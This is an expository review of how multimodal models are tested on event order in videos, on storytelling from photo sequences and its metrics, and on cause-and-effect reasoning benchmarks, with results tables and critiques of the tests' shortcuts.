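The human scores are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 questions per task, so they are only rough.

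GPT-4o lost points on the eight-clip videos in *What Happens When* because it overlooked or misnamed actions, although the paper presents the drop from four clips to eight as a failure to grasp order. GPT-4o named 92.4% of the actions in these videos, and its longest common subsequence with the true order covered 91.9%, so nearly every action it named was in the right order. If it had a 92.4% chance of naming each action, independently, it would name all eight 53% of the time (0.924⁸), which is close to its score of 51.7%.

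LLaVA-OneVision-7B, by contrast, had trouble with order. It named 79.6% of the actions, but only 57.9% were in the right order relative to one another.

GPT-4o's lower scores on the other two tasks are harder to explain. Perhaps the model can describe a video from start to finish but has trouble when it must count clips without writing them down. VECTOR is also limited because its videos join unrelated clips with sharp cuts. They resemble a slide show more than an activity, so a good score doesn't show that a model can follow how one event leads to the next.

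### Repeats with models from 2025 and 2026

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest repeat of these experiments. It examined 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks and tested shuffling on 51 of them with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. After shuffling, the median result was 96% of the original accuracy. When the models saw only one continuous tenth of the video, the median fell to 78%.

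They also tried attacks that use less of the video, or none of it. On 35 benchmarks, programs given no frames came within five percentage points of Gemini 3.5 Flash with the full video. On 17 of these, the programs needed only the answer options or the most common answer position. TempCompass is one of the 17 even though it passed the reversal test, so a benchmark can depend on order by one measure and still have many questions that can be answered without the video.

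The results are better for the 15 benchmarks whose papers claim to test temporal reasoning. Models still kept over 90% of their accuracy on six of them when the frames were shuffled, but shuffling had more effect where easier shortcuts had been ruled out. Seven of the 15 had already passed every test for shortcuts based on words, single frames or captions, and shuffling cut accuracy by at least a quarter on six of those seven.

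Song, Xu and colleagues then collected 840 of the hardest questions that passed their checks. GPT-6 Astra, using tools to inspect the videos, scored 79.3% on them, compared with 18.7% from the words alone. On the questions about time, it scored 83.7% and people scored 68.0%, though the human score apparently comes from only about 25 questions. The leading models of late 2026 clearly use the pictures, but these questions about time cover counting and speed as well as order, and there is no score for GPT-6 Astra with shuffled frames.

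Sadhu and Cooper ran a smaller study of four open models, before and after extra training. One of their tests has 105 questions about what would have happened in a scene of colliding objects if one object had been absent. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.1% with ordered frames, 40.0% with shuffled frames and 17.1% with no frames. Across this test and two sets of real videos, 38 of 41 comparisons showed no statistically clear advantage from order. The tests were too small to settle whether order helps, since the typical margin of error was about five points either way. The models also saw only eight frames per video, which may have missed the decisive moments.

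### Are models just looking at a bag of frames?

Reversal gives the best evidence against the conclusion some researchers draw from such results, that models in general treat a video as a "bag of frames", an unordered pile of pictures. A model that ignored order would score the same whichever way the video ran, and one that was merely confused by the reversal would score closer to chance. On Vinoground's two-option caption questions, all three of Xue and colleagues' models scored between 36% and 39% on reversed videos, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Their scores were this low because they often chose the caption that matched the reversed video.

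*From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained to judge statements about event order. Their scores moved towards chance when the frames were shuffled and fell below chance when they were reversed. *Causality Matters* (2025) examines a model's internal processing and reports that reversing the video also reversed the pattern of which frames influenced the answer most. This would not happen if the model were only collecting content from the frames regardless of order.

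Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, made this test more exact by marking each answer against both the original video and the reversed one. On reversed clips from TVBench, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the answer that fitted the reversed version 79% of the time for direction of movement (chance is 25%) and 77% of the time for changes of scene (chance is 50%). Molmo2-8B did so 60% and 78% of the time.

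The two models use different cues for the order of events. Each frame carries a position number inside the model, and Rahman reversed the frames without changing their numbers. Qwen3-VL-8B still mostly reported the reversed events, but Molmo2-8B switched to the original events in 67% of the movement questions and 85% of the scene questions. In normal use the numbers match the order of the frames, so this difference doesn't affect the score.

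The evidence from everyday actions is weaker. When asked which action came first or last in a reversed video, the two sizes of Qwen3-VL scored only 57% and 55%, where chance is 50%. People's movements may be hard to recognise when played backwards, which is a reason to prefer tests that rearrange whole events.

Rahman also found that models lean towards answers that fit the usual direction of events. TempCompass contains 95 clips that are reversed recordings. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56% on these and 79% on the original versions. In three-quarters of its errors on the reversed clips, it gave the answer that would be right for the original, about twice the share expected from random mistakes. For example, when construction footage was played backwards, so that a building appeared to come apart, models answered that it was being constructed.

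How much shuffling lowers a model's score depends heavily on the question. On TempCompass, it lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 15 points on average, but by 30 points on questions about the order of events and about one point on questions about what someone is doing.

Models can use the order of frames and still fail to notice that a clip is running backwards. Xue and colleagues showed models a clip and its reversal and asked which was which. GPT-4o was right 53% to 54% of the time, and nearly every open model gave the same answer whatever it saw. The task requires knowing how the world normally changes as well as seeing the order of the frames.

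### Which prediction and storytelling tests have had these controls

Controls for prediction tests have mostly checked whether models can answer from the text alone. VLEP and FutureBench both have text-only baselines. There seem to be no published results with shuffled or reversed frames for VLEP, FutureBench, AVEP or TwiFF-Bench.

The closest result is for EgoPlan-Bench, a planning test in which a model chooses the next action towards a goal. *Video-Index* reports that 96% of the accuracy on this test remained when the pictures were shuffled, but that accuracy was only 29%. If the questions have four options, guessing would give 25%, so accuracy could fall only about four points before reaching chance.

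For prediction, a more useful control would show the model only the last frame before the cut. If the score stays the same, the model is predicting from the current state of the scene and doesn't need the earlier events. The people who checked FutureBench removed items they thought could be answered from a single frame, but that doesn't measure how well a model does with one.

Ordering tests have gone further. SPLICE includes caption-only scores, and TempVS includes a text-only filter. In Li and colleagues' meme test, shuffling panels that were already in the right order lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 90.5% to 73.0% in one setting and from 94.8% to 71.3% in another. But the task was to restore the order, so shuffling made the question harder and could not show whether answering it depended on order.

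No one seems to have tested written stories, including those for VIST, in this way. Shuffling is harder to score for stories because they have no single right answer, but a tester could give a model the same photos forwards and backwards and check whether the order of events in the story reverses too. Xue and colleagues did something similar with video descriptions. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a clip as "unwrapping" whether it played forwards or backwards, although in one direction the person was wrapping the object up.

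## Stories written from photo sequences and how they are judged

One set of photos can support many good stories, so a storytelling test has no single correct answer. Researchers score stories on how closely they resemble human ones, how well they fit the photos and how smoothly they read. Almost none of these scores would change if the photos were in a different order.

### How VIST was made

Most of this research uses VIST, the dataset that Huang and colleagues released in 2016. They first searched photo titles and descriptions on Flickr for phrases such as "John's birthday party" to find the kinds of event people tell stories about. They then collected 10,117 albums, each with 10 to 50 photos taken within a 48-hour span. The search term "beach" produced the most albums, 684.

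Online workers saw each album's photos in the order the photographer took them. Two workers per album each picked at least five photos, arranged them, and wrote a sentence or phrase for each one. Three more workers then chose one of these two sequences and wrote a new story for it. Workers could skip an album that had no story in it, such as pictures of a coin collection.

A model therefore receives the photos in the order one worker chose for the story. That order probably matches the order of the events in most cases, but the workers were free to rearrange the photos.

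VIST has three layers of text for the same photos:

- captions by workers who saw each photo on its own
- captions by workers who saw the whole sequence but still only described each photo
- stories

The words most typical of the single-photo captions include "man", "sitting" and "standing", while those most typical of the stories include "went", "decided" and "today". A photo can show that someone is sitting, but not that they have decided something.

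*VIST-GPT* (Gado, Taliee and colleagues, 2025) reprints a five-photo sequence with a story about a man called Steve. Snow has buried his car overnight, and he has to dig it out to get to an appointment. He sees that the house across the street is snowed in too. Some neighbours come to help, but they can't free the car, and he has to call and cancel. Captions could have described the car, the snow, the house and the men digging. The story adds the appointment, which explains why Steve is in a hurry and why the failure matters.

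### How weakly word overlap matched human ratings

To find a quick automatic score, Huang and colleagues had five people rate each of 3,000 VIST stories on how strongly they agreed that they would like to use such a story to share their own photos with friends. The researchers then compared these ratings with three automatic measures of how similar each story was to other stories for the same photos. On a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation with the ratings was 0.22 for METEOR, 0.18 for Skip-Thoughts and 0.08 for BLEU.

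Squaring the correlations shows that METEOR accounted for about 5% of the variation in the ratings, and BLEU for less than 1%. People wrote all 3,000 stories, and the correlations might have been higher if the sample had included the really bad stories that a program can produce. Huang and colleagues recommended METEOR as the best of the three metrics, but still considered human judgment the most reliable.

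"Visual Storytelling" shows that a higher score can come with a worse story. Barring one of its programs from repeating a content word within a story raised the average METEOR score from 27.8 to 30.1. For one set of family photos, though, the rule replaced a closing sentence about a happy dog with "The boat was a little too much to drink".

### Film scenes with recurring characters

Another way to get better stories is to start with better image sequences. *Visual Writing Prompts* (2023) argues that people should be able to follow a sequence as a story before anyone writes text for it. The images must show several different but related events that make up a plot and centre on recurring characters whom readers can easily recognise.

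In their 2025 survey, Surikuchi and colleagues measured how alike neighbouring images were in datasets for five tasks, using 100 examples of each. Neighbouring images were least alike in VIST, which is built from photo albums, and the survey describes such photos as only loosely forming a narrative.

The Visual Writing Prompts dataset has about 12,000 stories written for roughly 2,000 sequences of five to ten film shots instead of photos. In one sequence, a pupil called Reese keeps raising her hand and a teacher called Matthew notices. Matthew's action depends on Reese's, whereas photos of a sandcastle and a picnic may be unrelated.

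### Scores that do not need a reference story

Later metrics score a story without comparing its words to another story. *Not (yet) the whole story* (Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle, 2024) combines three of them.

GROOViST measures grounding, meaning how well the text matches the images. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the noun phrases in the story, such as "the candles" or "a wish".
2. It compares each phrase with regions of the photos, using a model called CLIP that places pictures and words on a common scale, and keeps only the best match.
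3. It measures how far that match lies above or below the average for all noun phrases in the dataset.
4. It gives concrete words more weight than abstract ones, so "candles" counts for more than "wish", and divides the total by the number of phrases.

RoViST-C measures coherence with a small language model trained to estimate the probability that a sentence follows from those before it, and averages this probability over the story. RoViST-NR measures repetition by counting the words shared between sentences and between phrases within each sentence. A score near 1 means little repetition.

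Rearranging the photos without changing the story would not affect any of the three scores. GROOViST can match a phrase to a region in any photo, wherever that photo comes in the sequence, and the other two metrics don't use the photos.

RoViST-C does respond to sentence order, but it has learned the order in which sentences usually come, so in this respect it measures script knowledge. If a family lights the birthday candles again for a late guest, an accurate story could get a lower coherence score than one that puts the events in their usual order.

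### Measuring the distance from human stories

A high score on these metrics isn't necessarily good. A list of captions would be very well grounded, and a story with no repeated words would be odd to read. Surikuchi and colleagues therefore score a human story and a model story for the same photos and measure how far apart they are. With C for coherence, G for grounding, R for the repetition score, and H and M for human and model, the distance is

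d = (|C_H − C_M| + |G_H − G_M| + |R_H − R_M|) / 3

Suppose a human story scores 0.95 for coherence, 0.80 for grounding and 0.96 for repetition, and a model's story scores 0.85, 1.00 and 0.90. The differences are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.06, so the distance, which is their average, is 0.36 / 3 = 0.12. If the model's grounding score were 0.60, the distance would be the same, because the measure penalizes a story that follows the photos too literally as much as one that departs from them.

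The paper prints the scores for one real VIST sequence, a barbecue. The distances in the last column follow from the formula.

| Storyteller | Coherence | Grounding | Repetition score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.993 | 0.933 | 0.968 | – |
| TAPM | 0.992 | 0.597 | 0.938 | 0.12 |
| LLaVA | 0.999 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.16 |
| GLAC Net | 0.974 | 0.336 | 0.960 | 0.21 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.294 | 1.024 | 0.884 | 0.29 |
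| AREL | 0.562 | 0.348 | 0.670 | 0.44 |

BLIP-2 wrote plain captions, such as one about a hot dog cooking on a stick, and got the highest grounding score and the lowest coherence score. In LLaVA's story, someone drops a hot dog into the fire and everyone laughs, which may never have happened. This story scored slightly higher on coherence than the human one.

Over the whole VIST test set, LLaVA came closest to the human stories, with an average distance of 0.16, against 0.214 for TAPM, a storytelling system one-fiftieth its size. Surikuchi and colleagues then improved TAPM with a newer language model. They asked five annotators per model to compare 100 stories from the improved TAPM and 100 from LLaVA with human ones. The annotators apparently preferred the human story in 57% of cases for the improved TAPM and 46% for LLaVA. They preferred the model's story in only 6.2% of cases for the improved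 TAPM and 16.6% for LLaVA, and otherwise rated the two stories about equal.

The distance was only weakly related to these preferences. For LLaVA, it averaged 0.240 when annotators preferred the human story and 0.226 when they found the two similar, a difference that could easily be chance. Annotators said they marked down stories that listed events without an overall narrative, and they liked expressions of emotion. The three metrics don't measure either of these.

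### VIST-GPT and the limit of the grounding score

Gado and colleagues built VIST-GPT by training an existing video model on VIST, treating the five photos as frames of a video. Two versions of the system use the same trained model with different settings and instructions. Version 2 has to write five sentences, one for each photo. The table gives average scores on 900 test sequences.

| Storyteller | Grounding | Coherence | Repetition score | Distance |
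|---|---|---|---|---|
| AREL | 0.600 | 0.569 | 0.833 | 0.240 |
| MCSM+BART | 0.865 | 0.665 | 0.900 | 0.098 |
| VIST-GPT, version 1 | 0.940 | 0.750 | 0.882 | 0.055 |
| VIST-GPT, version 2 | 0.996 | 0.784 | 0.930 | 0.046 |
| People (worked out from the distances) | about 0.93 | about 0.84 | about 0.95 | – |

Version 2's grounding score of 0.996 is already above the human average, which is apparently about 0.93. Its stories are more literal than people's, and grounding accounts for the largest part of their remaining distance from human stories. A higher score would increase that distance. Surikuchi and colleagues give 1 as the maximum for grounding, but the limit is not exact, since BLIP-2's captions for the barbecue scored 1.024.

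Gado and colleagues' distances also look smaller than they would under Surikuchi and colleagues' original method. Their figures are consistent with averaging the scores over all stories before taking the difference. If a model's grounding is 0.2 too high for one story and 0.2 too low for another, that calculation gives a distance of zero, while the original method gives 0.2. The two papers' distances are therefore not comparable.

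Even the ranking for coherence depends on the metric. Version 2 scores higher than the older system MCSM+BART on RoViST-C (0.784 to 0.665) but lower on UniEval, another automatic measure (0.855 to 0.914).

One of version 1's stories shows how little a story needs to do to earn such averages. For photos of two skateboarders, version 1 wrote that the narrator went to the skatepark, brought a friend, had a great time, brought skateboards and did a lot of tricks. These sentences could be reordered without making the story worse. Order matters in the human story, which follows the session from a warm-up jump to the narrator's first successful attempt at a difficult trick.

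### How human and model stories differ

Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, looked more closely at how stories hold together. They took 60 film sequences from Visual Writing Prompts and compared the human stories with stories by five models from 2024 and 2025. They used five measures:

- **Focus** is the average number of mentions per person or thing, divided by the number of people and things that the story keeps mentioning. It is high when a story stays with a few characters.
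- **Variety of links** is the number of different kinds of connection between neighbouring passages, such as cause or time, divided by the number of connections.
- **Topic change** is how often the topic changes from one passage to the next.
- **Character persistence** is how steadily the film's characters appear throughout the text.
- **Character grounding** combines GROOViST with a check on whether characters appear in the text when they appear in the pictures.

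| Measure | People | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | InternVL3-78B | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Variety of links | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Topic change | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Character persistence | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Character grounding | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
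| Average of the five | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

People led on every measure except character grounding, where four of the five models scored higher. Ilinykh and colleagues suggest that human writers move further beyond what the pictures show. Some of the human leads, including those over Claude and GPT-4o for variety of links, are too small to be statistically clear.

A higher score probably doesn't always mean a more coherent story. For example, a text that changed topic with every passage would get a perfect score for topic change. The measures are reliable evidence that the models write differently from people, but less reliable evidence that they write worse.

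Length also affects the comparison. The human stories averaged 76 words and the model stories 177, and a longer story has more people and things to mention, which tends to lower its focus. Ilinykh and colleagues repeated the test with instructions that asked for coherence and led people to write about 165 words. On the 54 sequences they kept, human focus fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.64 to 0.66. On the five-measure average, the human lead over GPT-4o shrank from 0.040 to 0.012, and the lead over Claude shrank less, from 0.083 to 0.068.

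*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) concludes that the models' fluency hides a lack of underlying coherence. Lappin co-wrote the comparison, but this conclusion is stronger than its figures support. A lead of 0.012 over a model from 2024 is weak evidence of a deep difference, and the comparison includes none of the leading models of late 2026.

When a program labelled the connection between each pair of neighbouring passages, the human stories had a notably larger share of causal links than any model's. Most models relied more on links of time. In the classroom sequence, one person gave a reason for Reese's raised hand by first explaining that she is the only pupil who knows the answer. GPT-4o's opening only described the gesture: "In a lively classroom, Reese eagerly raises her hand".

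The pictures are given in order, so "then" is nearly always a safe link between passages, and a model's preference for temporal links is not evidence that it understands time. A causal link is riskier because the writer has to commit to a reason. But the writer may invent that reason, so a larger share of causal links doesn't prove that the writer worked out the causes from the pictures.

Human stories were also harder to predict. Ilinykh and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. Using Qwen3-VL, they found an average perplexity of 13.6 for human stories and between 3.1 and 4.3 for the various models' stories. The models may keep to the most usual course of events, but they may simply share a style of writing. *Coreference as an indicator of context scope in multimodal narrative*, an earlier study by Ilinykh, Lappin and colleagues,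 found that people switched between characters in highly varied ways and that models were less able to keep track of such mixed references.

### Models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, and they rarely cover event order directly. For *Context-aware Visual Storytelling with Visual Prefix Tuning and Contrastive Learning* (2024), 75 people rated stories for grounding, coherence, interest and informativeness. A rater might give a story a lower coherence score because its events are in the wrong order, but the four ratings would not show that this was the reason.

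Researchers increasingly use multimodal models as judges instead. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such judges overlook a mistake by planting an error in good answers to questions about images, for example by changing a dalmatian to a labrador. The table shows the percentage of errors that didn't affect the verdict when the judges had only basic instructions.

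| Judge | Scoring one answer at a time | Choosing between the good and the faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 14.3 |

Telling the judges which aspects to score reduced the share of errors they missed when scoring single answers to between 25% and 33%. Sometimes a judge mentioned the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score. The test didn't involve stories, but a story judge has to notice the same kind of mismatch between text and picture, usually across several pictures.

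Judges can also lose track of contradictions within a text. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tested six language models on written stories, some of which contained an incoherent event, such as a vegetarian eating a cheeseburger. The models' internal activity differed quite clearly between coherent and incoherent stories where the problem occurred, but this difference had largely disappeared by the end of the story. When asked directly, the models generally identified the problem less often than was possible from their internal activity.

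Ianaro and colleagues found that their small models had trouble distinguishing correct picture sequences from faulty ones, especially when the fault was in the order. Their best specially trained judge chose correctly 82% of the time when the faulty sequence contained pictures from a different recipe, but only 62% of the time when two steps were swapped. Judges that scored one sequence at a time gave similarly high scores to ordered and shuffled sequences.

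Ianaro and colleagues found the same failures in two open models with around 30 billion parameters. They did not test the leading commercial models as judges in these comparisons. The best models of late 2026 might well do better, since they can reliably identify which of two visible actions came first. Human raters are also a weak standard here, since the correlation between their scores for the sequences was only 0.34.

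### What a good story proves about event order

For a typical VIST story, the model gets five photos in order and writes a sentence for each. The story therefore puts the events in the right order even if the model can't infer how one event led to another.

Passadakis, Song and Gatt (2025), in *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling*, describe a system in which one model captions each of five photos separately. A second model, without access to the photos, turns the captions into a story. The story keeps the observed order because the second model receives the captions in that order, but every connection between the events comes from that model's knowledge of language and of how events usually unfold.

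A fluent writer can also connect the same photos in almost any order. Photos of guests at the door, a child leaning over a birthday cake, and torn wrapping paper make an ordinary party story in that order. In reverse, they can become a story about a child who opens her presents at breakfast, has her cake at noon, and then greets friends who have come to take her to the cinema. Both stories fit their photos and read well, so a judge who saw only the second would have no reason to suspect that anyone had reversed the photos.

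Many VIST stories don't need such repairs. The best of Huang and colleagues' early systems wrote about a family that gets together for a cookout, has delicious food, has a happy dog with them, enjoys the beach and goes for a swim. You could reorder the food, the dog and the beach without anyone noticing. Order doesn't matter much more in the human story for the barbecue, which mentions the invitation first, but then a large fire pit, hot dogs, happy people and beer, most of which were probably there at the same time. A model could match human quality on such albums and still know very little about event order.

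The main storytelling experiments all kept the pictures in their original order, so they can't show whether a different order would have produced a different story. TempVS, which reuses VIST photos, gives better evidence about order because its questions have right and wrong answers.

A shuffling test for storytellers would have to examine how the story describes change, because the order of its sentences will follow the photos anyway. If the first photo shows Steve's car under the snow and the last shows it clear, a good story should describe someone digging it out. If the photos come in the opposite order, the story should describe fresh snow burying the car. A model that writes about a successful rescue both times has recognised the situation and supplied the usual ending. Few beach albums would work for this test, because most of their photos show no change that runs in only one direction.

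## Tests of cause and effect between events

At a level crossing, the warning lights always start to flash before the barrier comes down, but they don't lower it. An approaching train triggers both, and the barrier would still come down if the lights failed. A model that has learned this order can use the lights to predict that the barrier will come down and still be wrong about what lowers it.

Training on more video would not necessarily teach a model what causes what. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) presents the argument that a model trained to continue videos can never intervene in what it sees, which makes it nearly impossible for the model to tell correlation from causation. A child, by contrast, can push a toy and see what changes. The argument is weaker for multimodal models, because they also learn from text in which people explain causes.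 But their correct answers about causes may then come mostly from such text rather than from the video.

### Three levels of causal question

| Level | Example from a birthday party | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a cause | Why did the candle flames go out? | One earlier event that produced the outcome |
| Finding the necessary events | Which earlier events did this depend on? | Every earlier event, and a judgement about whether the outcome would have happened without it |
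| Saying what would have happened otherwise | What if they had been trick candles that relight? | Knowledge of how the change would affect later events, and of what else was about to happen |

The same event can count as a cause at one level but not at another. Suppose the child blows out the candles while her brother is leaning in to do the same. Her breath caused the flames to go out, but it wasn't necessary, because his would have put them out a second later. Lighting the candles was necessary, since an unlit candle can't go out, but few people would call it the cause.

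A video shows only what happened, so for the second and third levels, test makers have to rely on someone's judgement about events that nobody filmed.

### Naming a cause

NExT-QA, released in 2021, helped to move video questions from what people do to why they do it. A model can answer many of these "why" questions from script knowledge. For example, it can infer why a boy is crying next to an ice cream on the pavement from a single frame and knowledge of how children react to dropping one. A cause has to come before its effect, but Xue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B did almost as well on NExT-QA when they reversed the videos, so it can't be relying much on the observed order to find causes.

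VCOPA and VisCa, which ask for a plausible cause or effect, are also at this level. So is MuCR, a set of computer-generated pictures that Li, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Multimodal Causal Reasoning Benchmark* (2024). Volunteers wrote pairs of captions, such as a man driving too fast and the same man getting a speeding ticket, and image generators drew both scenes. The model sees the cause and picks the effect from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1 (2024), chose correctly 94% of the time when the scenes were in words and 87% when they were in pictures. People did better than every model, and their scores were no lower with pictures.

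Part of the models' drop comes from how they received the pictures. Gemini 1.5 scored 66.5% when all the pictures were combined into one image and 83.5% with the best of the three formats Li and colleagues tried.

MuCR's main score probably does not measure causal knowledge. The volunteers wrote captions in groups of four with similar causes and effects but different visual details. In one group, a man, a woman, an old man and an old woman all drive too fast, and each gets a ticket or has to stop for the police. If the four options come from such a group, as the design suggests, knowing that speeding leads to tickets doesn't help, because all four options fit. The model has to find the option with the same person. In the text version, it can do that by matching the word "man", which might explain the 94%.

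### Finding the events that mattered

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) moved to the second level in *MECD* with a task called multi-event causal discovery. The model gets a video of everyday life, divided into 4 to 11 captioned events, and must identify which earlier events helped to cause the last one. GPT-4 drafted the answers, and five people corrected them by majority vote.

The goal was for models to reject two kinds of false cause. In the first, one event often comes before another but doesn't cause it. For example, cooks often add oil before vegetables, but adding the oil doesn't cause them to add the vegetables. In the second, the earlier event only brings a person or animal into the scene. A dog has to enter a room before it can run towards the camera there, but entering the room isn't why it runs.

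| Solver | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always answering "not a cause" | 57.6 |
| GPT-4, captions only | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.5 |
| VGCM, trained for this task | 71.2 |
| People | 87.2 |

GPT-4o scored only 8 points higher than a program that never finds a cause. GPT-4, which had only the captions, scored 2 points higher than that program, so script knowledge alone does not seem to help much on this test. It could even lower a model's score, since a model that has learned the usual steps of frying vegetables may mistake their order for a causal link. GPT-4 may also just label too many events as causes.

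Models could still use another shortcut, because Chen and colleagues found that the event just before the last one was especially likely to be a cause. A program that always picked only that event would beat 57.6% if the event was a cause in more than half of the videos.

The researchers' own system, VGCM, uses an idea from economics called Granger causality. It hides one earlier event at a time and counts that event as a cause if hiding it clearly changes the system's prediction of the last event. Without further correction, this method would wrongly count the flashing lights at a level crossing as a cause of the barrier coming down, because the lights help predict that it will. Steps meant to remove such false causes, and to recover real causes that act through a later event, raised VGCM's accuracy from 67.0% to 71.2%.

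*MECD+* (2025) extends the task to all the causal links in a video, and its trained system beat GPT-4o by 5.8 points. *Perception Without Engagement* (2026) uses a similar task but alters the input in controlled ways to see whether a model's judgement changes. This is a better way to find out why a model fails than comparing accuracy alone.

*Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CounterVQA, which directly tests whether models can tell if one event was necessary for another. In one video, someone pours milk into a cup and then adds hot water to a mug. They would still have added the water without pouring the milk, because the second step follows the first but doesn't depend on it. In another, someone opens a drawer, takes out a bowl and puts a cucumber in it. They would not have put the cucumber in the bowl without opening the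 drawer.

Whether opening the drawer counts as a cause depends on the definition. Opening it made the bowl available, much as the dog's arrival made its later run possible. CounterVQA counts that as a causal link, but MECD's rule about mere presence might exclude it. A model could therefore lose points on either test for using the other's definition.

CounterVQA's scores are hard to trust. Qwen3-VL-8B got 60.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.5% and GPT-4o 6.2%. The published examples are all yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing would get about half right, so GPT-4o's score more likely reflects the form of its replies or the way the test scored them than its ability to judge cause and effect. Language models produced the causal links behind the questions, although people agreed with roughly 90% of those links. There is no human score for comparison.

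### What would have happened otherwise

The newest scores at the third level come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DMC-CF*. Annotators watched 1,614 short real videos and wrote 5,317 "what if" questions. Take a video in which a man pushes a wooden block along a rough board and the block slows to a stop. The test can ask four kinds of question about it, as in this example based on its template:

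- **One change, answer "yes".** If the board were perfectly smooth, would the block keep sliding?
- **One change, answer "no".** If the board were rough, would the block keep sliding? The "change" is what really happened.
- **Two changes, answer "yes".** If the board were smooth and the man pushed the block, would it keep sliding? The second "change" is also something that really happened.
- **Two changes, answer "no".** If the board were smooth but the man never pushed the block, would it keep sliding? The second change cancels the effect of the first.

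Guessing would give 50% on each kind. The scores are percentages.

| Model | One change, "yes" | One change, "no" | Two changes, "yes" | Two changes, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.3 | 88.2 | 73.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 84.4 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 39.0 |
| Claude 4 | 72.6 | 85.0 | 69.9 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.9 | 90.5 | 61.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 42.8 | 92.4 | 28.5 | 68.1 |

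The last model shows why the "yes" and "no" columns should be read together. It has the best score in both "no" columns, but it seems to answer "no" to most questions about an outcome that the video does not show. Zhang and colleagues suggest the same explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro does well on both kinds of one-change question, so it can't be answering "no" by default.

The fall to about 50% on the last kind of question seems to reflect a failure to combine two changes, though flaws in the test may explain part of it. A multimodal model wrote the second change and drew the causal diagram that determines the correct answer. People checked 50 of these questions for irrelevant content and for how much they depend on the video, but apparently didn't check whether the answers were right. Without a human score, it is unclear how many of the answers a careful viewer would dispute.

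Script knowledge and everyday physics could help a model here too. The annotators' questions average 53 words, enough to describe much of the scene, and anyone who knows about friction can answer the question about the smooth board without watching the video. The people who checked the 50 questions gave them 3.2 out of 5 for dependence on the video. CausalVQA also has "what if" questions, but Foss and colleagues removed the questions that a model could answer from text alone.

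One test in Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* for physical reasoning pairs videos that differ only slightly but have opposite answers to the same question. A model that relies on how such events usually unfold, rather than on what the videos show, will tend to give the same answer to both and so get one wrong.

### Why surprising events are useful

A model that follows the video and one that relies only on what usually happens will give the same answer unless something surprising happens. In one video, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree. A viewer might expect him to miss or the tree to wobble, but the ornaments fly off towards a woman, and she falls to the ground. To explain why she is on the floor at the end, a model has to use what the video shows.

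*Black Swan* (2024) applies this idea to 1,655 short "fail" videos from YouTube. Each video has a beginning, a surprising middle and an end. An annotator saw only the beginning and wrote three guesses about what would follow. After seeing the end, the annotator rejected the guesses that no longer fitted and wrote new explanations of the middle. The annotator then saw the whole video and checked the explanations again.

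The rejected guesses became wrong answers in the test, so a model that picks the most natural continuation of the beginning will often choose one of them. In 1,048 of the 3,825 multiple-choice questions, one wrong answer is instead an edited caption of the beginning, which should be easier to rule out.

| Solver | Middle hidden, three options (%) | Middle hidden, yes or no (%) | Whole video, three options (%) | Whole video, yes or no (%) |
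|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 55.9 | 59.3 | 69.6 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 | 63.2 | 71.0 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 62.4 | 79.3 | 60.1 |
| People | 90.0 | 85.3 | 95.3 | 92.0 |

Guessing among three options would give 33%. In the yes-or-no questions, the model sees more of the video than the annotator saw when writing an explanation, and must say whether that explanation still holds. The model is checking a belief it never held, although the researchers treat this as a test of revising a belief. *Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters-or Double-Down* (2025) tests revision more explicitly, by adding statements that strengthen or weaken a conclusion about a video.

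The forecasting part of Black Swan supports the idea that ordinary continuations are too easy. Models saw only the beginning of 20 videos and wrote what might happen next. Raters gave GPT-4o 3.72 out of 5 for correctness and people 3.38. Any sensible continuation counts as a good answer in this task, and script knowledge supplies many of them. People scored higher than GPT-4o, 4.11 to 3.41, when the task was to explain the hidden middle and the answer had to fit an unusual ending, though these samples are small.

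Some of GPT-4o's mistakes look like script errors. In one video, a garbage truck malfunctions, but the model based its answer on the fact that garbage trucks pick up garbage.

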